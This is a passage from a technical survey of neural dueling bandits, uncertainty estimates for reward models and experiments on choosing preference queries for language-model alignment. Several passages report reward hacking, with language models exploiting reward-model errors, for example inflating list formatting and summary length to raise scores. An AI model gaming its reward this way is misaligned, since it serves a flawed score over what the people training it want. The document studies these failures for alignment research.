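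Suppose a learner repeats a duel with a utility gap of 5 and a feature difference of length 1. After n answers, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 12/√n. If ε₀ is low enough to have no effect, the weighted V gives a width of about 0.08/√n, which is 150 times too small. The theorem compensates with a confidence multiplier that contains the factor 8κ, but the experiments set this multiplier to 1.

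The regret bound also gains little from the weighting. Up to logarithmic factors it is of order

√(dT) + d√(Σₜ vₜ) + T d³ D^(4/3)/m^(1/6),

where vₜ is now the true variance of the t-th answer, m the network's width, and D a measure of how far the network's predictions are from the true utilities. Without the weighting, the first two terms become d√T. The theorem assumes utilities between −1 and 1, so under the BTL model v is never below 0.105. The factor √(Σv) then lies between 0.32√T and 0.5√T, and the bound has the same order either way.

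### Why the required width falls to T^6

The proof assumes that the utility is linear in some feature map, f(x) = θ*·φ*(x), which is true of any function because f itself could be one of the features. The network must still approximate f closely, and the third term of the bound uses D to measure how closely it does.

Oh and colleagues lower the required width from NDB-UCB's T^14 to T^6 by bounding the norm of θ in two steps. They first compare the loss before and after training, which gives a bound that grows like √t and leads to an approximation error of order t/m^(1/6). This error stays bounded if m is of order T^6. At that width, they can repeat the argument to show that the norm of θ does not grow with t, which reduces the error to √t/m^(1/6). If this second bound were available from the start, a width of order T³ would be enough, as it is for Xu, Wen and colleagues' algorithm with numerical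 scores.

But two of the assumptions behind these results conflict. Both groups assume that the gradients of the features at two inputs differ by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. They also assume that the tangent-kernel matrix is positive definite. In their scaling, the kernel is the inner product of two gradients divided by the network width m, so the matrix can be positive definite only if the gradients at different inputs differ by an amount of order √m. The assumed constant therefore grows like √m. One term in the bound of Xu, Wen and colleagues is proportional to this constant divided by m^(1/6), so it grows with the width when it should shrink. Oh and colleagues' bound does not show the constant, but it probably has the same problem.

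Another reason for doubt is that the leading terms contain the number of features but no information gain. For a kernel as rough as the NTK with five inputs, the lower bound by Scarlett and colleagues suggests that worst-case regret must grow at least like T^0.9.

### Experiments with NVLDB

Oh and colleagues used the square and cosine utilities from the NDB-UCB experiments and added a quadratic one, with five options per round and five features. Over 20 random seeds, all versions of NVLDB had lower cumulative average regret than NDB-UCB, NDB-TS and two linear methods. The variance-aware versions usually did better than the unweighted ones.

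Weighting helped most clearly in a test on Statlog, a public classification dataset, where the better option won every duel. After 200 duels, the optimistic symmetric rule had an average regret of 0.017 with weighting and 0.199 without it. The theorem does not cover this test, because no finite utility gap produces a 100% win rate under the BTL model. In this test, a single duel also shows which of two options is better, regardless of the size of the gap.

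The next table gives the mean regret per duel on the square utility, first over 2,000 duels and then over 10,000.

| Rule | 5 features, width 500 | 5 features, width 1,000 | 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | 1.66 → 0.54 | 1.37 → 0.42 | 9.33 → 6.05 |
| Optimistic symmetric | 0.97 → 0.39 | 1.73 → 0.52 | 9.49 → 6.07 |
| Candidate-based | 1.13 → 0.46 | 1.54 → 0.51 | 10.76 → 6.73 |

If regret grew like √T, these means would fall by a factor of 2.2. With five features they fall by more than that, but with 20 features they fall by a factor of only about 1.6, which corresponds to regret growing roughly like T^0.7. Oh and colleagues nevertheless describe all these results as following the √T rate.

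The set-up behind the last column is also unclear. The main text gives the value 6.05 for 100 features, but the appendix gives it for 20. If the options had length 1, as the appendix states, the best of five would have a utility of about 9 on average and no option could fall below 0. A mean regret of 10.76 would then be impossible, so the figures must be on some other scale.

Exploring with last-layer features takes much less computing time than using the full gradient. On the same computer, 2,000 rounds took an average of 1.7 minutes with NVLDB and 48.8 minutes with the full-gradient method. Xu, Wen and colleagues found a similar saving with numerical scores. On Statlog, their last-layer method took 783 seconds for 15,000 rounds, while a method that used the gradients of all the weights took 19,028 seconds, even though it kept only the diagonal of its matrix.

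### Two responses with the same embedding

Frozen features fail most clearly when they omit a difference that matters. Suppose two medical answers differ only in one digit of a dose, the correct one is worth 2 units more, and the network gives both the same embedding. Their feature difference is zero, so every possible head predicts a tie. The confidence width is also zero before the first duel, so no rule that selects pairs by uncertainty will query this one.

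Querying the pair by chance would not help either. The better dose would win 88% of the duels, but the model gives each outcome probability 1/2 whatever θ is, so the fit would never change. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, keep one representative of each group of options with identical features. Their theorem still holds, but the representative may be the wrong dose.

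Language models do produce nearly identical embeddings for different inputs. *TIDE* (2026) measured the internal states of a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model on sentences that differ in a single token. The states stayed close until the last few layers, and for numbers they remained close even there. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that the final states of certain sequences with different endings become arbitrarily similar as the sequences grow, until the difference is too small for the computer's number format to represent. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes the common pattern of attending heavily to the first token as a way to keep such states apart. These results concern language models in general, and training on comparisons may separate responses that a base model does not.

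A small difference in the embedding is only slightly better than none. If two embeddings are 0.01 apart and their utilities differ by 2, the head must have a norm of at least 200. A learner that assumes a norm bound of B = 1 limits the difference in utilities to at most 0.01. With λ = 1, the pair also starts with a width of only 0.01, so the learner is unlikely to query it.

### The cost of missing features

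More generally, let ε be the best possible head's largest error in approximating the utility. For the two medical answers, ε is at least 1, because any head gives them the same value and so is off by at least half their difference in utility on one of them. As duels accumulate, the width shrinks but ε doesn't, so intervals based on the width alone eventually exclude the true utility.

One might expect an error of ε in the model to cost about ε per duel. Lattimore and colleagues show that with d features and numerical scores the cost can be √d times larger. Their algorithm has regret of order

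√(dT log(KT)) + εT√d log T,

where K is the number of options. When K is about as large as T, no algorithm can do better in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. With 4,096 features and ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.64 per duel even without its logarithm, and more data will not reduce it.

In the hard case, one option has utility 1 and all others have utility 0. Each option has a feature vector of length 1, and the vectors are so close to perpendicular that no inner product between two of them exceeds ε. If the head equals the good option's feature vector, it predicts 1 for that option and at most ε for the others, so the linear model is accurate to within ε. Yet with K options, a learner sees only zeros until it tries the good one, which takes (K + 1)/2 tries on average. The number of nearly perpendicular vectors that fit in d dimensions grows exponentially with d. With 4,096 features,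 guaranteeing an option within 2ε of the best can take about 2 × 10^55 queries, even without noise. If the goal is only to get within 183ε of the best, about 35,000 well-chosen queries are always enough, but for ε = 0.01 that still allows a loss of up to 1.8.

Ordinary prediction doesn't have this problem. If the test cases come from the same distribution as the training data, the mean squared error after n examples is of order d/n + ε², where ε² is not multiplied by d. A reward model can therefore predict held-out comparisons well and still mislead a search for the best response, because the search looks for exceptional responses, which have little effect on the average error.

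Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, prove the corresponding result for kernels. The extra regret is of order εT√Γ(T), and extra regret of order εT is unavoidable. Their results, like those of Lattimore and colleagues, are for numerical scores. In a duel, an error of ε in each utility changes the predicted gap by at most 2ε and the win probability by at most ε/2. Duels should therefore have similar extra regret, but a proof would also have to handle the logistic fit.

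### Remedies and their limits

If the learner knows ε, it can widen its intervals, as Bogunovic and Krause do by adding ε√(t/λ) to the confidence multiplier. When the learner repeats one measurement t times, the width for that measurement shrinks like 1/√t, so the added part of the interval settles at about ε. Widening does not help with identical embeddings, because any multiple of a zero width is still zero. The wider interval covers the closest function the model can represent, but the true utility may lie outside the interval.

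If ε is unknown, Bogunovic and Krause query the option whose value is most uncertain and eliminate options that appear suboptimal in phases, much as MR-LPF does. Each phase is twice as long as the last, so the number of phases grows only logarithmically with the number of queries. The learner may discard the best option, but it always keeps one that is nearly as good. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret has the same order as when ε is known. So a learner can choose queries by uncertainty even when its model is slightly wrong, provided it also eliminates options in phases. Lattimore and colleagues show that a standard optimistic algorithm without such phases can fail.

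Elimination needs a fixed set of options, but a language model keeps receiving new prompts. For changing contexts, Bogunovic and Krause run several copies of the optimistic algorithm with different guesses for ε and drop those whose total rewards are too low. A dueling learner doesn't observe rewards, so it would need another way to compare the copies.

All these methods limit the damage from missing features without adding any. One way to prevent the problem is to train the network so that distances between embeddings stay within fixed multiples of the distances between inputs. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) recommends this to prevent feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same region as familiar ones. The usual technique, spectral normalisation, limits how much each layer can stretch its input. But *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*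 (2021) points out that it is hard to choose a suitable distance between inputs for high-dimensional data. In text, for example, a wrong digit in a dose changes almost nothing by most measures of distance, while a harmless paraphrase changes nearly every word.

Separately trained networks in an ensemble may predict different outcomes for a duel between two responses that a single network embeds identically. A simpler safeguard is to use some comparisons on pairs chosen without regard to width, including pairs with nearly identical embeddings, and check the results against the predicted win rates. If either of two responses with the same embedding wins at least nine of ten duels, the features are probably missing a relevant difference between them, since a true tie would produce such a lopsided result only about 2% of the time.

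## Uncertainty estimates for large reward models

Nobody computes a width that accounts for every weight of a large reward model, because the matrix it requires would be far too large. The kernel form of the width needs only a table of similarities between past duels, but each similarity is an inner product of two gradients with one entry per weight. For a model with seven billion weights, the gradients for 60,000 duels would take up about 1,700 terabytes and would be out of date after every training step. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) likewise calls the exact curvature of the loss, which corresponds to this matrix, intractable for language models of a decent size.

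Developers therefore use estimates that are easier to compute. Most compare the scores that several versions of a model give to the same response. Others apply the matrix formula to a small part of the model.

### Ensembles

The most direct method is to train several reward models and measure how much their predictions differ. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, made several copies of a pretrained language model, gave each copy a new final layer with random weights, and fine-tuned it on a different random half of the human comparisons. They measured uncertainty as the variance of the predicted win probabilities across copies. Using K copies takes K times as much compute for training and scoring, and K times as much storage.

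Sharing one network avoids most of this overhead. The network converts each response into an embedding once, and K small heads with different starting weights score that embedding. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, uses 20 heads with two layers of 128 units each. For an embedding with 4,096 features, this adds about 11 million weights. Penalizing each head's distance from its starting weights keeps the heads from becoming too similar. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses linear heads with 20,480 trainable weights in total, on a model that occupies 9.34 GB.

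An epistemic neural network has an extra input, an index that selects one of many reward functions. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), each of 100 index values selects two small networks, whose outputs are added together. One network keeps its random starting weights, while the other learns from the answers. Where there are many answers, the second network learns to correct the first. Elsewhere the random outputs remain, so the 100 sums differ. The extra networks add less than 5% to a model with nine billion weights. The term "epistemic neural network" also covers simpler designs, such as the ordinary ensemble of heads on a frozen network in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026). *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) trains its epistemic network with a penalty on the distance from the starting weights.

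Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets each member of an ensemble change the features as well as the head. It freezes the pretrained weight matrices and adds to each the product of two thin trainable matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. *RewardUQ* trains eight adapters, each with its own head. They take little storage, but scoring a response requires eight passes through the whole network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles were better than linear heads at preventing reward hacking, where a language model exploits errors in the reward model.

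### Dropout and Laplace approximations

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. It sets a randomly chosen subset of the embedding's entries to zero, computes the score, repeats this with other random subsets, and takes the standard deviation of the scores. *RewardUQ* computes 20 scores this way, applying dropout just before the final layer so that the rest of the network runs only once.

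The spread depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses. For a linear head with weights θ, dropout rate p and feature difference Δ, the variance of the predicted utility gap is

p/(1 − p) · Σᵢ (θᵢΔᵢ)²,

if both responses lose the same entries and the model rescales the rest to keep the average score unchanged. The number of past duels does not appear in this formula. If ten duels and ten thousand duels lead to the same θ, dropout gives the same uncertainty in both cases.

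A Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the trained weights. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) derives it by expanding the loss to second order around its minimum, where the first-order term vanishes. For a linear head, the procedure has three steps:

1. Fit the head to the answers with a penalty on its size.
2. Compute H = λI + Σᵢ s'(gapᵢ)ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ, where gapᵢ is the fitted utility gap in the i-th duel.
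3. Use √(ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ) as the width of a pair.

This is the matrix-based width for last-layer features, with each duel weighted by the slope of the sigmoid. It again needs one matrix for the last layer. *RewardUQ* leaves out the slopes because they change whenever the head does, so including them would require recomputing the whole sum each time. But leaving them out makes the width in well-tested directions at most about half as large as it should be, because the slope is never above 1/4.

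*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) extends the method to LoRA weights, and *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies this version to reward models. To save memory, this version approximates the curvature of each layer by the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices. For an adapter matrix of 16 by 4,096 weights, this reduces 4.3 billion entries to about 17 million. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes the remaining steps, which are to add λI to the approximate curvature, invert the result to get a covariance Σ, and treat the model as linear around the trained adapter. The variance of the score is then JΣJᵀ, where J is the gradient of the score, so each new response requires a gradient.

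### Which properties of a confidence set remain

For a large reward model, none of these estimates has the theorems' guarantee that the confidence sets hold for all pairs and after every duel. The multiplier β is a hyperparameter, which *RewardUQ* sets to 2 for heads and dropout and to 0.5 for the Laplace approximation.

| Estimate | What it keeps | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-model ensemble | Disagreement tends to shrink where there are answers, and members can learn different features | Any sign of an error that all members share |
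| Heads or epistemic network | Disagreement tends to shrink on pairs similar to past duels | Any sign of a difference that the shared embedding omits |
| LoRA ensemble | The same as whole models, with much less storage | A precise width, since eight members give a standard deviation that is typically off by about 27% |
| Dropout | A range of predictions from one model | A width that must shrink as answers accumulate |
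| Laplace on the last layer | A width for each direction that shrinks with duels in that direction | Validity when the features are wrong or change |
| Laplace on LoRA weights | The same, for directions in the adapter weights | Validity far from the trained weights, where the linear approximation may fail |

As with the dueling kernel, the uncertainty that matters is in the gap between two scores, and ensemble members can disagree about both scores while agreeing on the gap. *RewardUQ* reduces this problem with a penalty that keeps scores near zero, but it still computes a separate interval for each response and combines their endpoints. The utility gap between two copies of the same response is zero, yet this method gives it an interval of −2βu to 2βu, where u is the uncertainty of one score. Computing each member's gap first avoids this. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* does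 so and finds that heads trained on the same data still disagree about the gaps.

### A tie and a disagreement

Suppose every member of an ensemble correctly predicts that two responses are equally likely to win a duel against each other. The uncertainty is then purely aleatoric, and the learner would gain no information from another duel. For a second pair, suppose half the members give the first response a 10% chance of winning and the other half give it 90%. The average is again 50%, but the uncertainty is now largely epistemic. If the first response wins once, Bayes' rule gives the members that predicted 90% nine times the weight of the others, and the weighted average rises to 82%.

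The entropy of the average prediction measures total uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the members' individual predictions leaves the information we expect an answer to give about which members are right. The table includes a third pair for comparison.

| Members' predictions | Average | Entropy of the average | Variance between members | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
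| All 50% | 50% | 1.00 bit | 0 | 0 bits |
| Half 10%, half 90% | 50% | 1.00 bit | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| Half 50%, half 90% | 70% | 0.88 bits | 0.04 | 0.15 bits |

Ranking by entropy places the first two pairs level and ranks the useless tie above the third pair. Ranking by the variance between members, or by expected information, puts the tie last. Gleave and Irving argue that the difference matters for human comparisons because the noise in the answers varies greatly between pairs and can obscure the epistemic part.

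Some reward models predict a mean and a variance for each response, on the assumption that the utility itself is noisy. *RewardUQ* classifies this variance as aleatoric, so it is the wrong quantity for choosing queries, even though the model outputs it as an uncertainty estimate.

### Calibration

When a model is calibrated, responses to which it gives, for example, a 70% chance of winning do so about 70% of the time. *RewardUQ* tested head ensembles, LoRA ensembles, dropout and the last-layer Laplace approximation, starting from models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights and training on up to 273,000 comparisons. It evaluated them on RewardBench, a separate public collection of comparisons. The average difference between predicted and actual win rates was typically below 0.10, and actual rates typically fell outside the predicted bounds by less than 0.04 on average. The researchers chose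 settings that kept these errors below 0.05 and 0.01 on data similar to the training data, which suggests that calibration is somewhat worse on less familiar comparisons.

No method was best in every setting, and the starting model mattered more than the method. Heads and the Laplace approximation did much better on networks that developers had already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

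These errors are averages over groups of pairs, so they are weak evidence about any individual interval. Suppose a model gives two pairs the same interval, 60% to 80%, and the true win rates are 40% and 100%. The interval misses both rates but contains their average, 70%, so the measured error is zero. A model that predicts 50% for every pair also has no calibration error, because the test counts each pair in both orders.

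For choosing queries, it matters more that disagreement is high where the model is wrong. Gleave and Irving tested this with simulated answers. They trained one reward model on all their comparisons of summaries and treated its win probabilities as the truth, so they knew the exact error of every other model. The rank correlation between an ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error, even though the models' win probabilities were well calibrated overall. The models had at most 1.3 billion weights and the task was narrow, so the correlation may differ for current reward models.

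### Responses unlike the training data

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on data similar to the training data. For the largest models, with three billion weights, accuracy on summaries was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

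The researchers then used one reward model to pick the best of several responses and the others to score that response. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the first gave these responses higher scores than models from other runs did, and this gap did not disappear with larger models. An ensemble built on a single pretrained model therefore underestimates the uncertainty about the quality of such responses.

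Even in the ensembles with different pretraining runs, all members learned to overrate the same features. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant to score highly with such an ensemble, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%. In the human comparisons, roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected answers used lists. In a similar test, summaries doubled in length. Because the members share these errors, a learner that ranks pairs by disagreement would be unlikely to ask people whether they prefer the lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that dropout and epistemic networks have the same weakness, because they don't measure distance from the training data either.

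### Errors that all members share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal errors that all its members share. Each score is the response's true quality plus the shared error and the member's own error. Disagreement between members depends only on their own errors. If the true quality were higher by some amount and the shared error lower by the same amount, all the scores would be unchanged.

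Afrin and Shihab also calculate how many independent members an ensemble is equivalent to. If J members have errors of equal variance with average correlation ρ, the number is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). In their test of reward models, four members were equivalent to about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of members would be equivalent to only 1.8. But they measured errors against another learned model. The true number may be higher, because that model's independent mistakes look like errors shared by the whole ensemble, or lower if it makes the same mistakes as the ensemble.

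Combining models from different developers does not solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to judge items directly, without training them as reward models. Together they were worth about two independent votes, both on language inference questions and on RewardBench comparisons. On one set of inference questions, unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges, so an ensemble can have zero disagreement and still be wrong about 9% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so better models may not help.

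Using different base models adds some diversity. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, two families of language models, on identical comparisons. When asked for the greatest thing ever, the Llama models favoured words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma models favoured words about love and relationships. Training on 77,000 comparisons narrowed this gap, and training on more than about 100,000 largely removed it in their own experiments. In another pair of reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the base model, the gap was still large after more than 630,000 comparisons. Twenty heads on a single Llama model could all inherit the same preference and show no disagreement about it. Comparing reward models from both families would reveal the difference,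 but only human answers can show which of them, if either, is right.

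## Experiments on choosing queries for language models

Using uncertainty to choose comparisons saves human effort only if those comparisons are more useful than the same number chosen at random. Random choice is a strong baseline because it needs no computation and already covers a wide range of prompts and responses. Researchers have mostly compared the two methods by having a large reward model or a language model judge answer the queries in place of people.

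### Neural-ADB

*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends NDB-UCB and NDB-TS so that the learner chooses the prompt as well as the two responses. The algorithm, Neural-ADB, searches all prompts for the pair of responses whose difference in reward is most uncertain, and selects that pair's prompt. It then picks two responses to that prompt as NDB-UCB or NDB-TS would, except that it never compares a response with itself.

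At the end, the trained network recommends one response for each prompt. The worst suboptimality gap is the most that any recommended response falls short of the best response to its prompt. If the shortfalls for three prompts are 0, 0.1 and 0.5, the worst gap is 0.5.

Verma, Lin and colleagues state that this gap shrinks at the rate √(d̃/T), where d̃ is the effective dimension, which would improve on earlier algorithms by a factor of about √(d̃ log T). If the confidence intervals hold, the loss at any prompt is at most a multiple of the width of the interval for comparing the best response with the recommended one, so narrowing every interval keeps the loss small.

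But the theorem that bounds the widths is wrong, because it uses an upper limit on how much the duels reveal in each direction of feature space where it needs a lower limit. Suppose there are two features, and the learner spends one of its T duels on the second feature and the rest on the first. According to the theorem, every width falls like 1/√T, yet the width along the second feature never changes after that one duel. A wide network makes the problem worse, because T duels can cover at most T directions and the theorem requires far more than T weights.

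The selection rule has a related weakness. Suppose a prompt has two good responses, A and B, and a response C that looks poor even on an optimistic estimate. Neural-ADB always duels A against B for this prompt. The pairs that include C stay wide, so the learner may keep choosing this prompt instead of others. Dueling the widest pair would avoid this. All widths would fall to order √(Γ(T)/T) and the gap to order Γ(T)/√T, which matches the rate of the earlier algorithms up to logarithmic factors.

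Verma, Lin and colleagues tested Neural-ADB on simulated data, without a language model. They generated answers from the BTL model for square, sine and cosine utilities, with 10 options, 20 features and 10 runs per setting. They compared Neural-ADB with random choice and with earlier active methods, some of which they also gave a neural network. The UCB version of Neural-ADB had the smallest worst gap for the square and sine utilities, and the lowest mean gap and average regret for all three.

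### Designs based on last-layer features

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, took a rule from classical experimental design and applied it to the last layer of a reward model. Their D-optimal design looks for the batch of duels that maximises the determinant of

Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ,

where pᵢ is the predicted win probability and Δᵢ the feature difference. With two features, two evenly matched duels along the same feature give a determinant of zero, because they reveal nothing about the other feature. One such duel along each feature gives 1/16. If one of the two goes 98 to 2, the determinant drops to about 1/200. The design therefore favours duels that are both varied and reasonably close, whereas NVLDB's weights favour lopsided ones.

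Finding the best batch exactly would take too long, so Shen and colleagues calculate how much each pair contributes to the determinant of the whole pool and choose the pairs with the largest contributions. This is fast, but two nearly identical pairs contribute nearly the same amount, so a batch may include both.

One study compared eight rules for choosing which pairs of responses to label. It used prompts from Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, with responses from three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each round drew 500 prompts with 10 responses each, formed a pool of 20,000 pairs, and labelled between 125 and 1,000 of them. Existing reward models provided the labels. The learner was a small network on top of fixed embeddings, retrained after every batch. The study measured how well this network ranked 500 new responses to each test prompt, and how good its top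 choice was.

Over five random seeds, the D-optimal designs did best on both measures and were the most stable. They beat, among others, rules that choose the duels closest to 50–50, choose the largest predicted gaps, or maximise the same determinant without the factor p(1 − p). Shen and colleagues plot these results but do not say how many labels the designs save. Smaller batches worked better, and so did comparing responses to different prompts. Such comparisons make sense only if utilities have the same scale across prompts, and people may struggle to judge whether a good poem is better than a good tax explanation.

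Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to choosing pairs by width alone. If the whole interval for a utility difference lies above zero, the learner already knows which response is better, however wide the interval is. Their greedy rule therefore selects the pair with the largest value of

βσ(x, x') − |estimated difference|,

which is the amount by which the interval must shrink before it excludes zero. In the running example with options A, B and C, this is 0.3 for A against B, 0.1 for A against C and 0.4 for B against C. Both rules pick B against C, but they disagree about the runner-up: the width rule prefers A against C, and the greedy rule prefers A against B.

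The greedy rule can need far fewer duels than the width rule. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a utility gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. Finding the better option in every pair takes about 10,000 duels with the width rule and 200 with the greedy rule, up to constants and logarithmic factors, because the greedy rule uses most of its duels on the pair with the smaller gap.

However, the theory assumes that no pair is exactly tied. If a pair is tied, the greedy rule will eventually choose that pair for every remaining duel, much like the rules that González and colleagues warned about. Zhao and Jun report that their method produces more accurate reward models and better choices among several responses than existing methods, on both synthetic data and real preference datasets. They do not settle how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained with it.

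### Exploration while the language model learns

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* reported early evidence that using uncertainty to choose queries helps. Its best method, double Thompson sampling with an epistemic neural network, needed far fewer queries than one without active exploration. The experiments trained only the reward model on the answers and kept the language model fixed.

Later methods choose the pair of responses to suit the situation. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) has separate rules for live users and hired annotators, and for annotators it looks for the comparison with the most uncertain outcome. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* can pair the current best response with either another strong response or the one whose chance of winning is most uncertain.

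Asghari and colleagues updated the reward model and the language model together after every 64 comparisons. They started from a Gemma model with nine billion weights and used up to 200,000 prompts on topics such as writing, coding and mathematics. For each prompt, the current language model wrote 16 responses, and the learner chose the pair whose predicted win probability varied most across its 100 reward functions. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human comparisons simulated the preference between the two responses.

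This method matched the win rate of the standard offline method with fewer than 20,000 comparisons instead of 200,000. The tenfold reduction reflects other changes besides the choice of queries. The offline method collects all its comparisons from the starting model before training on them, while the new method learns from the model's latest responses. The new method also adds a small positive constant to the training signal to prevent the late collapse in performance seen in earlier online methods.

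The right control for the effect of uncertainty is their online method with random pairs, which includes these two changes but picks two of the 16 responses at random to compare. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty each bring large gains, but they quantify only the combined gain. They also project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, which requires extrapolating the offline curve to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times as many as they collected.

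In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, a prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the smallest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the largest variance, which the uncertainty rule selects, is "positive" and "Neutral." The second comparison is more useful, but Asghari and colleagues produced these examples with the initial reward model, before training it on any comparisons. The reward functions then differ only because their starting weights are random, so the variance mainly reflects how different the two embeddings are. A rule that selected dissimilar responses might have found the same pair.

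### Nine rules under one protocol

*ActiveUltraFeedback* tested nine rules for choosing pairs of responses, using the same prompts for each rule. For each prompt, 30 open models from 12 families each wrote a response, and the rule selected one pair. A judge model with 235 billion weights scored responses from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average won.

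The researchers then used the resulting comparisons to train two versions of a language model with eight billion weights. They trained the first with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones without using a reward model, and tested it on four benchmarks for mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general preference. They trained the second as a reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2.

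The table's score gaps come from the main set of about 60,000 prompts. The gains are percentage-point improvements over the starting model, averaged over that set and three others with up to 272,000 prompts.

| Rule | Pair it selects | Gap in judge score | DPO gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.96 | 4.3 | 28.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random responses and one of the others | 0.94 | 4.7 | 27.6 |
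| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | 3.32 | 12.1 | 32.8 |
| DeltaQwen | Responses from one large and one small Qwen model | 1.63 | 13.9 | 11.7 |
| InfoMax | Widest interval for the win probability | 0.51 | 1.6 | 28.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Best response in each of two random draws | 0.27 | 1.6 | 23.3 |
| MaxMinLCB | Leader and strongest potential rival | 0.18 | 1.0 | 22.4 |
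| DRTS | Best response in one draw, worst in another | 2.78 | 10.6 | 30.6 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible lead | 2.59 | 10.9 | 31.9 |

All three established dueling bandit rules did worse than random choice for DPO. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good responses, as intended, and even the rejected responses in their pairs scored about 4.6 or 4.7 out of 5. But DPO learns little from a pair of excellent responses. InfoMax, the pure uncertainty rule, often selected small, older models because their quality varied unpredictably from prompt to prompt.

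For training reward models, InfoMax matched random choice on average. It scored two to three points higher on three of the prompt sets and five points lower on the largest. The comparison favored the uncertainty rules because the researchers tuned each of them using the evaluation benchmarks, while random choice has no settings to tune.

The DPO gains closely follow the gap in judge scores, with a rank correlation of 0.82 across the nine rules on the main prompt set. *ActiveUltraFeedback* introduced two rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, to find pairs with large gaps. In the running example, DeltaUCB selects A against C because A's lead over C could be as large as 1.5. With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, these two rules produced better DPO models than random choice did with 60,000. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the original dataset.

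The advantage over random choice also depends on the training method. On the main prompt set, DRTS led random choice by 8.1 points with DPO, but only by 3.5 with IPO and 1.5 with SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. When InfoMax was used with IPO, the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 76% to almost zero.

### Where random choice does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-step rule in online DPO, where the model being trained writes the responses. The rule first selects the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable. For these prompts, it then selects the response pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward, calculated from the language model's own probabilities.

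The experiments used four models of up to seven billion parameters, trained on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with 10,000 examples for each setting. Active and random selection had the same labelling budget. Several reward models and versions of GPT-5 provided the labels. The main measure was how often the trained model's responses beat those of the starting model.

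The active rule had no consistent advantage. On one of the smaller models, with a GPT-5 version as judge, it did worse than random choice. It also took about 20 times as long per round. The extra time is a strong objection when another model supplies the answers within seconds, but a weaker one when experts charge for each comparison.

One possible benefit of the active rule appeared when Oh, Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness. Random choice reduced the model's score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average with one judge and 12.4 with another, while the active rule left the score almost unchanged. But the standard deviations for random choice were 15.9 and 14.1 points, so a few failed runs probably account for most of the difference. The effect was much smaller for the other models.

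This null result is weak evidence about confidence widths, because neither step of the rule measures epistemic uncertainty about the utility. Responses to a request for a poem are unpredictable because many different poems would satisfy it, and a large predicted difference means that the model is confident about which response is better. The result is better evidence against the two steps themselves, which are popular shortcuts.

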